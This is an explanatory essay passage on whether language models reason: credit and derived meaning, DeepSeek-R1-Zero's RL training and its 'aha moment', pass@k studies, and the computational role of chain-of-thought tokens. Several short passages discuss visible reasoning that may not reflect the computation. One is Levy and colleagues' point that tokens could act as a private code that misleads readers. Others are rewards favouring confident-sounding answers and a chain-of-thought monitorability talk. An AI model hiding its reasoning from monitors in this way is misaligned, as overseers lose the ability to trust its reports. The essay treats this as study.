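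Language models aren't lookup machines. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that they memorise some passages word for word, but have a limited capacity to memorise and produce text that wasn't in their training data. There are about 8 × 10^15 ordered pairs of eight-digit numbers, while the training text often has trillions of words, so hardly any of those sums can appear in it. If a model reliably adds eight-digit numbers, it can't be getting most of the answers from people who had already worked them out.

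### The people who wrote the training text

Rewards give developers little control over the content of what a model writes. Turing noted that when a teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of them given. A program that checks a model's answer to 27 × 14 likewise conveys only whether the answer was right. Most of what the model draws on comes from its training text, which includes many answers that people worked out, so perhaps those people deserve the credit for its reasoning.

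When a model simply reproduces a passage, the reasoning in it seems to belong to whoever wrote the passage. If a model prints Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number, the reasoning is Euclid's. The same is true of people. Block imagines someone with a photographic memory who conducts a brilliant philosophical conversation using lines that a team of philosophers has prepared for him.

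But Jones chose his pun for a particular conversation, and much of a pun's cleverness lies in how it fits what came before. Someone who wrote a forum post, by contrast, never saw the question a user asks a model years later. If the model uses the post to answer that question, the network has matched the post to the question.

A language model can match a problem to the wrong solution, as ChatGPT did when it gave the usual series of crossings for Cappelen and Dever's altered river puzzle. Those crossings came from other people's reasoning about the original puzzle and didn't apply to the altered one.

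Credit is harder to assign when a model learns a method from people and applies it to a new case, as Nye and colleagues' scratchpad models did with the school method of addition. The researchers supplied the method but didn't invent it, and neither did the models or the schoolteachers who teach it.

A pupil drilled in multiplication still does the reasoning herself when she works out 27 × 14 instead of copying 378 from the back of the book. Similarly, the fact that developers trained a model to write steps does not show that the developers did the reasoning.

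The comparison with a pupil has limits. Turing divided the making of an adult mind into its initial state, its education, and its other experience. A teacher controls only some of the education, whereas developers choose the network's design, its training text and its rewards. A pupil can also ask why a method works, or decide to do something else. But it is hard to see why the developers' greater control would make the reasoning theirs. If parents chose every book their daughter read and every game she played, we still wouldn't say that they had done her sums.

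Control does matter to who is responsible for a mistake. If a trainee at an accounting firm gets a sum wrong, the client complains to the firm, although the trainee did the sum. A developer may be responsible for its model's mistakes in the same way. Separating responsibility from reasoning is harder on Boghossian's view, because he counts being answerable for one's reasoning as part of what makes it inference. On his view, a model that can't be answerable doesn't infer, but it doesn't follow that its developers made the inference.

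### Borrowed meaning

Another version of the objection would apply even if every answer were new. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, introduces it with an encyclopedia, which contains information about thousands of things only because people made it for that use. Suppose someone loads it onto a computer that answers typed questions. Users might think they were talking to somebody, but the answers would still be about things only because of what people do with them. Philosophers call this derived intentionality ("intentionality" means being about something). Human thoughts supposedly have original intentionality, which they don't get from anyone else. Dennett credits John Haugeland with discussing the distinction.

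On this view, "270" and "108" stand for numbers only because people read them that way. The network manipulates marks, and the reasoning exists for the people who wrote the training text and the people who read the output.

John Searle is the best-known defender of the view. In 1980 he imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside take the results for sensible answers, but he doesn't understand any Chinese. He concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding, which applies equally to a program that nobody designed. Searle also allowed that people might build a machine that thinks, if it reproduced the powers of the brain that produce thought.

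Dennett responds by denying that human meaning is original. His main example is the part of an American drinks machine that recognises quarters. When a quarter goes in, the device enters a state that means, roughly, "here is a quarter". If a worthless piece of metal puts it into the same state, that is a mistake. Suppose the device is then moved to Panama, where certain quarter-balboa coins have the same size and weight as American quarters. There, accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, although nothing inside the device has changed.

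Dennett thinks the difference depends on why the device is there. If the local Pepsi dealer chose it because it could recognise balboas, its first acceptance of a balboa is correct. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but its states can acquire the new meaning once someone sees that it is useful and starts using it to detect balboas.

Believers in original intentionality can accept all this about coin detectors, but Dennett applies the same rule to people. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, quotes a passage in which Dennett argues that a shopping list in someone's head is no more meaningful in itself than one on paper. Natural selection designed us as survival machines for our genes, and Dennett thinks the meaning of our thoughts depends on that purpose. If he is right, derived meaning can't prevent a machine from reasoning,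 because human reasoning has derived meaning too.

Nanay replies that Dennett's argument works only if natural selection explains our minds the way a programmer's design explains a program. Some philosophers of biology doubt that it does. Elliott Sober argues that selection only eliminates individuals. Suppose an animal inherits a useful trait from her mother, who had it because of a mutation. Her uncle lacked the trait and died young. The mutation and inheritance explain why she has the trait, and her uncle's death seems irrelevant. Karen Neander replies that selection can help to explain traits when changes accumulate over generations. Dennett's argument needs something like Neander's position, which is controversial.

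### How training can give a state a function

Sober's argument is weaker when applied to training a neural network. The optimiser repeatedly adjusts the same network in the direction that lowers its error, so training directly helps to explain why the network has its particular weights. Goldstein and Levinstein mention this difference from natural selection, in which mutations are random, and say that it doesn't seem to matter for the theory of meaning they are considering. It may even help their case.

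According to the theory, what a state represents depends on its function. Toads, for example, have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Natural selection preserved these states because they helped toads catch flies, and so the states acquired the function of detecting such objects. Having a function also makes it possible for a state to be wrong. Millière and Buckner use the similar example of a frog whose "fly" state sometimes responds to a bee. If the state meant whatever caused it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong.

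Learning, like evolution, can give internal states functions. When a model has to predict the verb after "The keys to the cabinet", a state that tracks whether the subject is plural helps it choose "are" over "is", and training strengthens states that help. That function concerns language, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that next-token training can also select for states that track the world, because a model would predict a physics textbook better if it represented some physics. Millière and Buckner doubt that next-token prediction alone is suited to this. They report a proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that training on human preferences can make up for this. Such training favours internal states that contribute to factually accurate answers, so those states can acquire the function of representing facts about the world.

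The proposal depends on what people reward. If they prefer confident answers to accurate ones, training will favour whatever makes the model sound confident. Training on checked answers sets a stricter standard, since whether 378 is correct doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Such training can still strengthen a shortcut that happens to produce the right number.

Developers choose the rewards, so in a sense these functions come from the developers' purposes, just as a sheepdog's talent for herding comes from the purposes of the people who bred it. But the dog still has to see the sheep itself. Similarly, developers who reward correct sums set the standard of success, but the network develops the states that meet it, and the developers don't know which states training will strengthen or what each will come to track.

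Other philosophers think that a model's words can inherit their meanings from the training text without acquiring new functions. Someone who knows very little about Aristotle can still talk about him because she learned his name from other people, who learned it from others, in a chain that leads back to Aristotle. A model's use of the name may continue the same chain. Millière and Buckner raise the difficulty that models can also name things that aren't in the training text, such as parts of a picture they have just made out of typed characters. Philosophers disagree about whether naming something requires an intention to refer to it, and whether models can have such an intention.

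Even if a model's words get all their meaning from people, it doesn't follow that its reasoning comes from them too. A student who learns that Socrates died in 399 BC and Aristotle was born in 384 BC can work out for herself that they never met, even though she got the names and dates from other people.

The objection from design therefore works best against particular answers in which a model repeats reasoning that someone else has already done. Searle's argument, if sound, would still mean that no program reasons, whether or not it had a designer. If a model uses a method to reach an answer that nobody gave it, the reasoning doesn't become the developers' just because they trained the model to write steps.

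## What was trained in and what appeared untaught

When developers reward a model only for right answers, it may also begin checking its work and starting over when an approach isn't working. Researchers often call such behaviour emergent. Whether the label fits depends on what the developers rewarded and on what the model could already do before this training.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

"Emergent" can mean that an ability appeared although nobody trained the model for it specifically. It can also mean that an ability missing in small models appears without warning in larger ones. Højer mentions both meanings in one sentence of his history of the field, which cites DeepSeek's claim that reasoning emerges spontaneously and an older claim that some behaviours emerge unpredictably. An ability can be emergent in one sense and not the other. A pupil may suddenly get the hang of long division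 after months of drill, while a child who moves to another town picks up the local accent slowly, without being taught.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, collected tasks on which smaller models did little better than chance, while models above a certain size did much better. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, argued that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. If an answer has five digits and only a perfect answer counts, a model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3%. At 80% per digit it will score 33%, and at 95% it will score 77%. The skill grows steadily, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, sharp jumps became gradual improvements.

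That dispute was about whether these abilities appeared suddenly. It did not settle whether anyone had taught them to the models, and reasoning models have made that the more important question.

### An experiment with almost no instructions

The main evidence for untaught reasoning comes from the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, which DeepSeek released in January 2025 and published in revised form in *Nature* that September. It describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, and R1, the product that DeepSeek built from it.

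For R1-Zero, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to a base model with 671 billion weights without first training it on worked solutions. They suspected that human solutions would limit the model, partly because people tend to leave out their checks and second thoughts when they write up an answer.

The model did get one instruction. Before each question came a short text about an assistant that "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then gives the answer, with each part between its own pair of tags. A program gave one reward for a correct final answer and another, with equal weight, for using the tags. It ignored what the model wrote between them. DeepSeek therefore asked for reasoning, or at least for text of that kind, but didn't specify what it should contain. (A reward for the outcome doesn't ensure that the steps are sound or that the answer depends on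 them, as *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found.)

In 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, with one attempt at each problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, it rose from about 55% to 90%. Its responses also grew much longer. Three experts listed words that suggest second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and by the end of training R1-Zero used them five to seven times as often as at the start.

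### Scoring attempts against each other

The training method explains how a behaviour can spread without anyone asking for it. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at the same question, 16 in R1-Zero's case. The method scores each attempt by comparing its reward with those of the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and std(r) is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards in the group vary. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at 27 × 14, with a reward of 1 for ending in 378 and 0 otherwise, and two of them are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A right attempt scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The scores change with the number of right answers:

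| Right attempts out of 8 | Score of each right attempt | Score of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success or failure has a large effect on training. If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from the reward.

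The optimiser then makes every token of a right attempt more probable and every token of a wrong attempt less probable, in proportion to the score, while other terms in the formula keep each change small. Every token in an attempt shares the same score, so a "wait" in a successful attempt becomes more probable whether or not it helped. But if attempts with a "wait" succeed more often than attempts without one, the word becomes more probable over many groups of attempts. Self-checking can therefore spread without being rewarded directly, as long as it occurs now and then and tends to accompany right answers.

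The formula can also favour behaviour that doesn't help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, noticed that GRPO divides each attempt's effect by its length. If a wrong attempt scores −0.58, the penalty per token is 0.0058 for a 100-token answer but only 0.00058 for a 1,000-token one. GRPO therefore penalises long wrong answers less per token, and rewards short right answers more. Liu and colleagues trained a small model with and without this division and the division by the standard deviation. Without them, the model's responses still grew as its rewards rose, but no longer out of control, and its wrong answers were much shorter.

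So Kambhampati and colleagues had good reason to blame the formula for some of the growth in R1's traces, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. The formula favours short right answers, yet Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's right answers averaged 4,965 characters, compared with 621 for its base model. Part of that growth must come from R1-Zero solving harder problems than the base model could, since those need longer solutions.

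### The "aha moment"

In DeepSeek's best-known example, from partway through training, R1-Zero was solving an equation with one square root inside another. It squared both sides twice, got a fourth-degree equation, and then wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that this was an aha moment for them too.

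R1-Zero's next steps were less impressive. It squared both sides, as it had the first time, and then proposed squaring them again. DeepSeek's excerpt ends before a better method appears, so it includes the announcement of a discovery but not the discovery itself.

DeepSeek also presents the "aha moment" as a sudden change during training. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and it reports that this made both accuracy and response length jump. Longer responses leave more room for the model to reconsider earlier steps, so this engineering decision may explain part of the suddenness.

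Whether the behaviour was untaught depends on what the base model did before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave 500 problems from MATH to the same base model that DeepSeek had started from, and some of its solutions already contained "Aha!" and "wait". One solution included a stage direction about an awkward silence and then continued, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." This fits DeepSeek's own counts if the habit was rare at first and training made it common.

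Liu and colleagues also tested whether R1-Zero was more accurate when it reconsidered its work. They took questions on which it sometimes did so, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the responses with and without reconsideration. For nearly half the questions, the responses in which the model reconsidered were no more accurate. This is weaker evidence against self-checking than it seems, because a model may be more likely to check its work when a solution is already going badly.

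### What DeepSeek added by hand

DeepSeek deliberately trained its product, R1, to write its reasoning traces in a chatty style. It collected R1-Zero's successful solutions, had people rewrite some of them more conversationally, and gave those to a language model as examples for rewriting many more, which people then checked. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 uses "I" much more often because DeepSeek found that users prefer it. One solution in R1's training data begins, "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem". DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, trained it on about 800,000 further examples, and used other models to reward helpful and harmless answers.

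DeepSeek acknowledges that R1's "vivid reasoning patterns primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and warns that they may lead users to trust the model too much.

R1's style did not make it good at mathematics. After the first round of rewritten examples, accuracy on the AIME fell from R1-Zero's 77.9% to 59.0%. More reinforcement learning and more examples raised it to 79.8% in the finished R1, only slightly above R1-Zero. R1's tone is therefore weak evidence of what emerges without teaching. R1-Zero is better evidence, though it too started from a base model trained on a great deal of text.

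### Habits from the training text

In January 2025, the abstract of *DeepSeek-R1* said that R1-Zero "naturally emerges" with powerful reasoning behaviours. The later version adds that the base model's training text was full of mathematics and code, so it included many examples of people working through problems. Some of the web pages in it contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek concludes that the base model could already produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning picked out the good ones and made them more likely.

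In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) show that the gains from reinforcement learning can depend heavily on the base model. They gave the same training to two base models of about the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on a number game called Countdown. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player has to make 32, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models were poor at the game before training. Afterward, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

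Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' solutions: checking a result, backtracking from a dead end, setting a subgoal, and working backwards from the target. Qwen had these habits before reinforcement learning, especially the first two, while Llama mostly didn't. So the researchers first trained Llama on a small set of solutions written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed the habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen.

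When the example solutions contained only meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30–35%, so extra tokens alone didn't help. But when the examples displayed the habits and ended in wrong answers, Llama improved just as much as with right ones. The examples had to show how to search for a solution, and the reward taught Llama which searches succeed. Reinforcement learning then strengthened checking and backtracking, while the other two habits faded. Late in its training, Qwen stopped commenting on its failed attempts and tried one combination after another until one worked.

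Llama could also learn these habits from ordinary web text. Gandhi and colleagues continued its next-token training on mathematics pages selected to contain more of the four habits, and afterwards it improved about as fast as Qwen.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports similar training on ten base models. All ten became more accurate and nine wrote longer responses, but their behaviour developed in different ways. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the same Llama model as Gandhi and colleagues, this time on mathematics problems. Its average score on five tests rose only from 3.3% to 6.8%. When they first trained it to predict more mathematical text, reinforcement learning raised its score from 6.0% to 14.8%.

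Some reported gains also come from a poor starting measurement. One of Alibaba's mathematical base models averaged 24.2% on the five tests with the usual prompt template, and reinforcement learning raised this to 42.1%. But before reinforcement learning, the same model scored 33.1% without any template, so about half of the apparent improvement came from undoing the template's effect on the score.

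### Facts and procedures

If language models only retrieve approximate answers, we might expect them to draw on training pages with similar sums. Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) tested something close to this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They estimated how much each document in a sample of 2.5 billion training tokens had influenced the answers of two models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 35 billion.

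For factual questions, the models relied on mostly different documents for each one, as one would expect if a page about Paris doesn't help with a question about Madrid. For simple mathematical questions, a document that influenced one answer often had a similar influence on answers to other questions of the same type. Many of the most influential documents showed how to get a solution with a formula or code. For example, a page that explains how to split up a product would help with both 27 × 14 and 31 × 12, even though neither problem appears on it.

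That is evidence against the idea that the models looked up the answers, at least on these tasks. It also suggests that the methods were not entirely untaught, since people had written them down and the models learned them through next-token training, although nobody had chosen those pages to teach them.

Developers can also provide such lessons on purpose. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes training language models on abstract, structured data before they read any ordinary text, and compares this to infants stacking blocks before they learn about the world. This made later training on language, code and mathematics more effective, so a model can learn something useful about procedures from data that contain hardly any facts. If developers chose the data to teach procedures, what the model learned from them was trained in, even if the data contain no rule for multiplication.

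### Knowing how and knowing when

Even if a base model has the right habits, it may not use them at the right time. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate having the habits from using them at the right time by rebuilding reasoning models out of their base models.

The researchers sorted a reasoning model's sentences into between 5 and 15 types, such as checking a result or backtracking, according to the activity inside the network. For each type, they found a vector that made the base model write that type of sentence when added to its internal numbers. They then had the base model solve problems. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's internal activity to choose which vector to add. They left the base model's weights unchanged and steered only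 about 5–12% of its tokens.

For four models trained from their base models by reinforcement learning alone, this hybrid recovered on average about 76% of the improvement in mathematics. For four others, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's written solutions (a method called distillation), it recovered only about 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation gives it new ones.

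The hybrid uses so few vectors that it can't simply be copying out stored solutions. But its base model doesn't reason unaided, because the trained model makes every decision about when to check and when to turn back. Those decisions are a large part of being good at mathematics. A pupil who can check a sum, but never does when she has made a mistake, still has something important to learn. The experiment is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning builds on existing abilities than that base models already know how to reason, as the title claims.

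### Rare successes made common

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked a simpler question: whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve any problem that its base model can't. They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

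pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model that solves a problem in only 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts, a measure called pass@256. If training raises its success rate on a single attempt, or pass@1, to 50%, users will see a large improvement, but pass@256 will rise only to almost 100%. Reinforcement learning that mainly makes rare successes common should therefore raise pass@1 and hardly change pass@256, while reinforcement learning that teaches the model to solve new problems should raise both.

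Yue and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 others. These are the percentages it solved:

| | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Other problems, 1 attempt | Other problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
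| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The trained model became far more reliable, but it could no longer solve some problems that the base model sometimes got right. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern with other models, in programming and in problems with pictures. On the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On one set of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved all but one of those.

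A model given enough attempts will sometimes guess right. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the model's solutions to the hardest problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school word problems that the base model rarely solved and, leaving aside a doubtful case, for five of six AIME problems.

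One of the solutions printed as correct shows how hard this is to judge. The problem concerns 900 residents who own various combinations of four things, and asks how many own all four. Twice, the base model gets a negative number, writes that "there is an error in our calculations", and tries again, before it reaches the correct answer, 73. So a model with no reinforcement learning was checking its own results and backtracking. But in its last attempt, it adds up the possessions as 1,924 when the total is 2,024, and then subtracts 805 when it should subtract 905. Its method was sound, but it got the right answer only because the two mistakes happened to cancel out.

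Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning keeps a model within the limits of its base model. But a model distilled from R1, meaning trained on R1's solutions, did better than its base model however many attempts each was allowed, so a stronger teacher can pass on something that models didn't learn through trial and error.

### Whether more training finds something new

The experiment stopped after only 450 steps, whereas R1-Zero trained for 10,400, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would change the result. Researchers at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that it would. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and other tasks. They report that it solved some problems that the starting model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it had. However, DeepSeek had already distilled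 that starting model from R1, so the result concerns what reinforcement learning can add to a model that has already learned from a stronger one.

The scoring method explains why new solutions are hard to find. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one right answer about 28% of the time, so the model often has something to learn from. If its success rate is one in 100,000, almost every group scores zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that in ordinary training on checked answers, the problems that most need a new approach therefore provide no reward. The paper argues that training needs some structure from outside, and that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training tasks, can supply it and move the limit. What a model learns on easier problems may raise its success rate on a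 hard one enough that some attempts earn a reward, and the model can then learn from those. Because a planned sequence of tasks is a kind of teaching, abilities gained this way would be new but not entirely untaught.

Pass@256 is also a flawed measure of what a model can do, because someone has to pick out the right answer among 256, and the base model can't reliably do that itself. We wouldn't normally say a student can solve a problem if she hands in 256 solutions and leaves the teacher to find the right one. By that standard, a model whose success rate rises from 2% to 50% has gained an ability, even if its base model could already produce every step it takes.

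In long solutions, greater reliability on steps a model can already do is almost indistinguishable from a new ability. A base model that gets each step of a 100-step proof right half the time has about a one in 10³⁰ chance of completing it, so no realistic number of attempts would produce the proof. If training raises the success rate to 99% per step, the chance of completing the proof rises to about 37%.

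This may be how reasoning models solve problems that nobody had solved before. The unit distance result cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has published too little about its training methods. If reinforcement learning only made rare successes common in that case, the base model must already have been able to produce, occasionally, every step of an argument that no one had written down.

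## What the intermediate tokens do for the computation

Reinforcement learning makes long written solutions more common because they lead to right answers more often. Writing helps, even though the network already has the whole question in its input, partly because the network can do only a limited number of operations in sequence before it has to output a token.

### Why one forward pass runs out of steps

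Imagine five upturned cups in a row, with a ball under the second. Someone swaps the cups two at a time, and you have to work out where the ball ends up. Here are six swaps, written as pairs of places:

2–5, 1–3, 4–5, 1–4, 2–3, 1–5

The ball moves from place 2 to place 5, stays there during the second swap, moves to 4 and then to 1, stays there, and finally moves to 5. Each update depends on the one before, so the obvious method takes one step per swap.

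A transformer can't use this method in a single pass if the list is long. Each layer handles all the positions at once, but can use only results from the layers below it. A network with 100 layers can therefore do about 100 rounds of work in sequence, however many swaps the list has. The speaker in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, explains that a result from an upper layer can reach the lower layers at later positions only through a visible token.

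A quicker method combines consecutive swaps in pairs. Each pair amounts to a single rearrangement of the cups, and the network could work out all of these rearrangements at once. It could then combine the results in pairs, and repeat this until one rearrangement remained. Six swaps take three rounds this way, a thousand take ten, and a million take twenty. The number of rounds still grows with the list, however, while the number of layers stays the same.

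Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from an earlier proof about transformers that answer immediately. Whatever its weights, such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, if each component can check whether most of its inputs are on and the number of components grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The cup problem is among the hardest in a class called NC¹, where the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the length, as the rounds do in the pairing method. Complexity theorists generally assume that TC⁰ doesn't contain all of NC¹. If they are right, no transformer can solve the cup problem in one pass for lists of every length. (It takes five cups to make the problem this hard. For four or fewer, mathematicians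 know of circuits with a fixed number of layers.)

### One written token for each swap

Now let the model write down the ball's place after every swap:

| Last token in the text | Next swap in the list | Token the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the start) | 2–5 | 5 |
| 5 | 1–3 | 5 |
| 5 | 4–5 | 4 |
| 4 | 1–4 | 1 |
| 1 | 2–3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1–5 | 5 |

Each pass has to do only one update. The last token gives the ball's current place, attention retrieves the next swap, and the network computes the new place. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that for any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input once while moving between a fixed number of states, some transformer can do this. In the cup problem, the states are the five places. The transformer needs one token for each input symbol and one more for the final answer.

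Finding the right swap is the hard part of the proof. After writing three places, the network needs the fourth swap, so it has to track how many places it has written. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, attention averages over a start marker, which counts as 1, and the tokens written since, which count as 0. The average shrinks as the text grows, so it encodes the network's progress as a fraction. A further operation matches this fraction to the right place in the list.

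With five places and ten possible swaps, there are only 50 updates. A network could memorise all 50 and still follow a list of swaps that nobody had written before, as long as it reliably found the next swap. Even if the network retrieved each step from memory, the steps together could therefore amount to a general method, and the whole process might not be retrieval.

Merrill and Sabharwal also work out how much a given number of tokens can add. They write CoT(t(n)) for the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) intermediate tokens when the input has n tokens, and they prove that:

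TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

The left half means that whatever a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do in t(n) steps, some transformer can do with t(n) tokens. The right half means that a computer could imitate the transformer with memory roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. Together with a similar limit on time, this gives the following results:

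| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most, problems that need very little memory (about log n) |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, including the cup problem |
| About n² | Also whether one-way roads lead from one town to another |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the class P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of n |

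A short chain of thought adds little. For a thousand swaps, log n is about ten tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which so few would help. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the number of tokens is unlimited. This fits the earlier result that a Llama model can in principle run any algorithm.

These theorems are about what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights. Merrill and Sabharwal construct their transformers by hand and assume a slightly unusual design, in which a layer can rescale part of a vector separately from the rest. They point out that their proofs don't show training would find such weights.

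The limits hold for trained models, because no choice of weights avoids them, but they concern inputs of unlimited length. With the pairing method, a network with 100 layers could in principle follow far more swaps than would fit in any context window. If a real model loses track after fifty swaps, the theorem doesn't explain the failure, which more likely comes from what the model learned in training.

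The proofs also don't depend on what the tokens mean to people. If the network wrote "cat" for place 1 and "dog" for place 2, and used the words that way on later passes, it would track the ball just as well.

### Tokens as a record of state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, build a general account of intermediate tokens on this idea. In computing, the state of a process is the information it needs in order to continue. Let Sₖ be the text after k passes, and let M stand for the network together with the software that picks a token. Then:

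Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Here ⊕ means adding the new token to the end, and S₀ is the user's question. Only the text carries over from one pass to the next, apart from stored numbers that the network could recompute.

Levy and colleagues compare the network to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds she forgets everything she has done, and in each interval she can read the board and add one word. She would probably write down intermediate results. She might do several calculations in her head for each word, so the board wouldn't record all her work, and she might use abbreviations that make sense only to her. Someone else reading the board could easily misunderstand it.

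Their main example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and count such things as the ways to arrange pairs of brackets. Each number comes from all the earlier ones:

Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀, with C₀ = 1

A program can extend the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 by reading the numbers so far and calculating the next one as 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. It needs all five earlier numbers to get 42, but they don't explain how it got there, because the list doesn't include the multiplication and addition.

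The list doesn't determine the method used to compute it. Another formula gets each Catalan number from the previous one alone, by multiplying it by (4n − 2)/(n + 1). For example, when n is 5, it multiplies 14 by 3 to get 42. A program that used this formula would write the same list but use only the last number in it at each step.

Levy and colleagues add two variations. In one, the program works out two numbers at a time and writes only the second, so the text reads 1, 5, 42 and a reader would not know that anything was missing. In the other, the program adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads. The text then reads 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which works just as well for the program but misleads anyone who reads the numbers literally. Levy and colleagues suggest that a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might also be a code for something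 else.

On this account, tokens could be essential to a computation without describing it. In the sum 27 × 14, the tokens 270 and 108 let the network finish the calculation, but they don't record how it got 270. Language models may not use anything like the shifted code, however. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that training on human language may incline a model to use words in roughly their ordinary sense, because a private code would go against what it has learned about which words follow which. If so, "270" in a model's working stands for 270, and the text is incomplete rather than misleading.

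The whiteboard comparison also leaves out the network's internal vectors. The network rebuilds these at every earlier position when it reads the text again, and later positions can draw on them through attention. It is as if the woman, each time she came back, also repeated the calculations she had done while writing each earlier word. Even a meaningless word could therefore be useful, because the network could do some of its computation at that word's position.

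### Replacing the steps with dots

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested this with meaningless text, a row of dots. They trained a small transformer, with four layers and 34 million weights, from scratch on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model is given a list of short strings of digits and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every column, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10.

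When given twelve three-digit strings, the model got every answer right if dots separated the question from the answer. Without dots, it got 66% right, little better than guessing, even though Pfau and colleagues trained it five times as long.

The puzzle suits dots because the network can work on its parts in parallel. At one dot, it can add 75 and 22 to get 97 while it adds the other pairs at other dots. In the next layer, it can check each sum against the rest of the list and find that 13 brings 97 to zero. To check that the model was computing at the dots, Pfau and colleagues froze most of it and retrained only the last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them.

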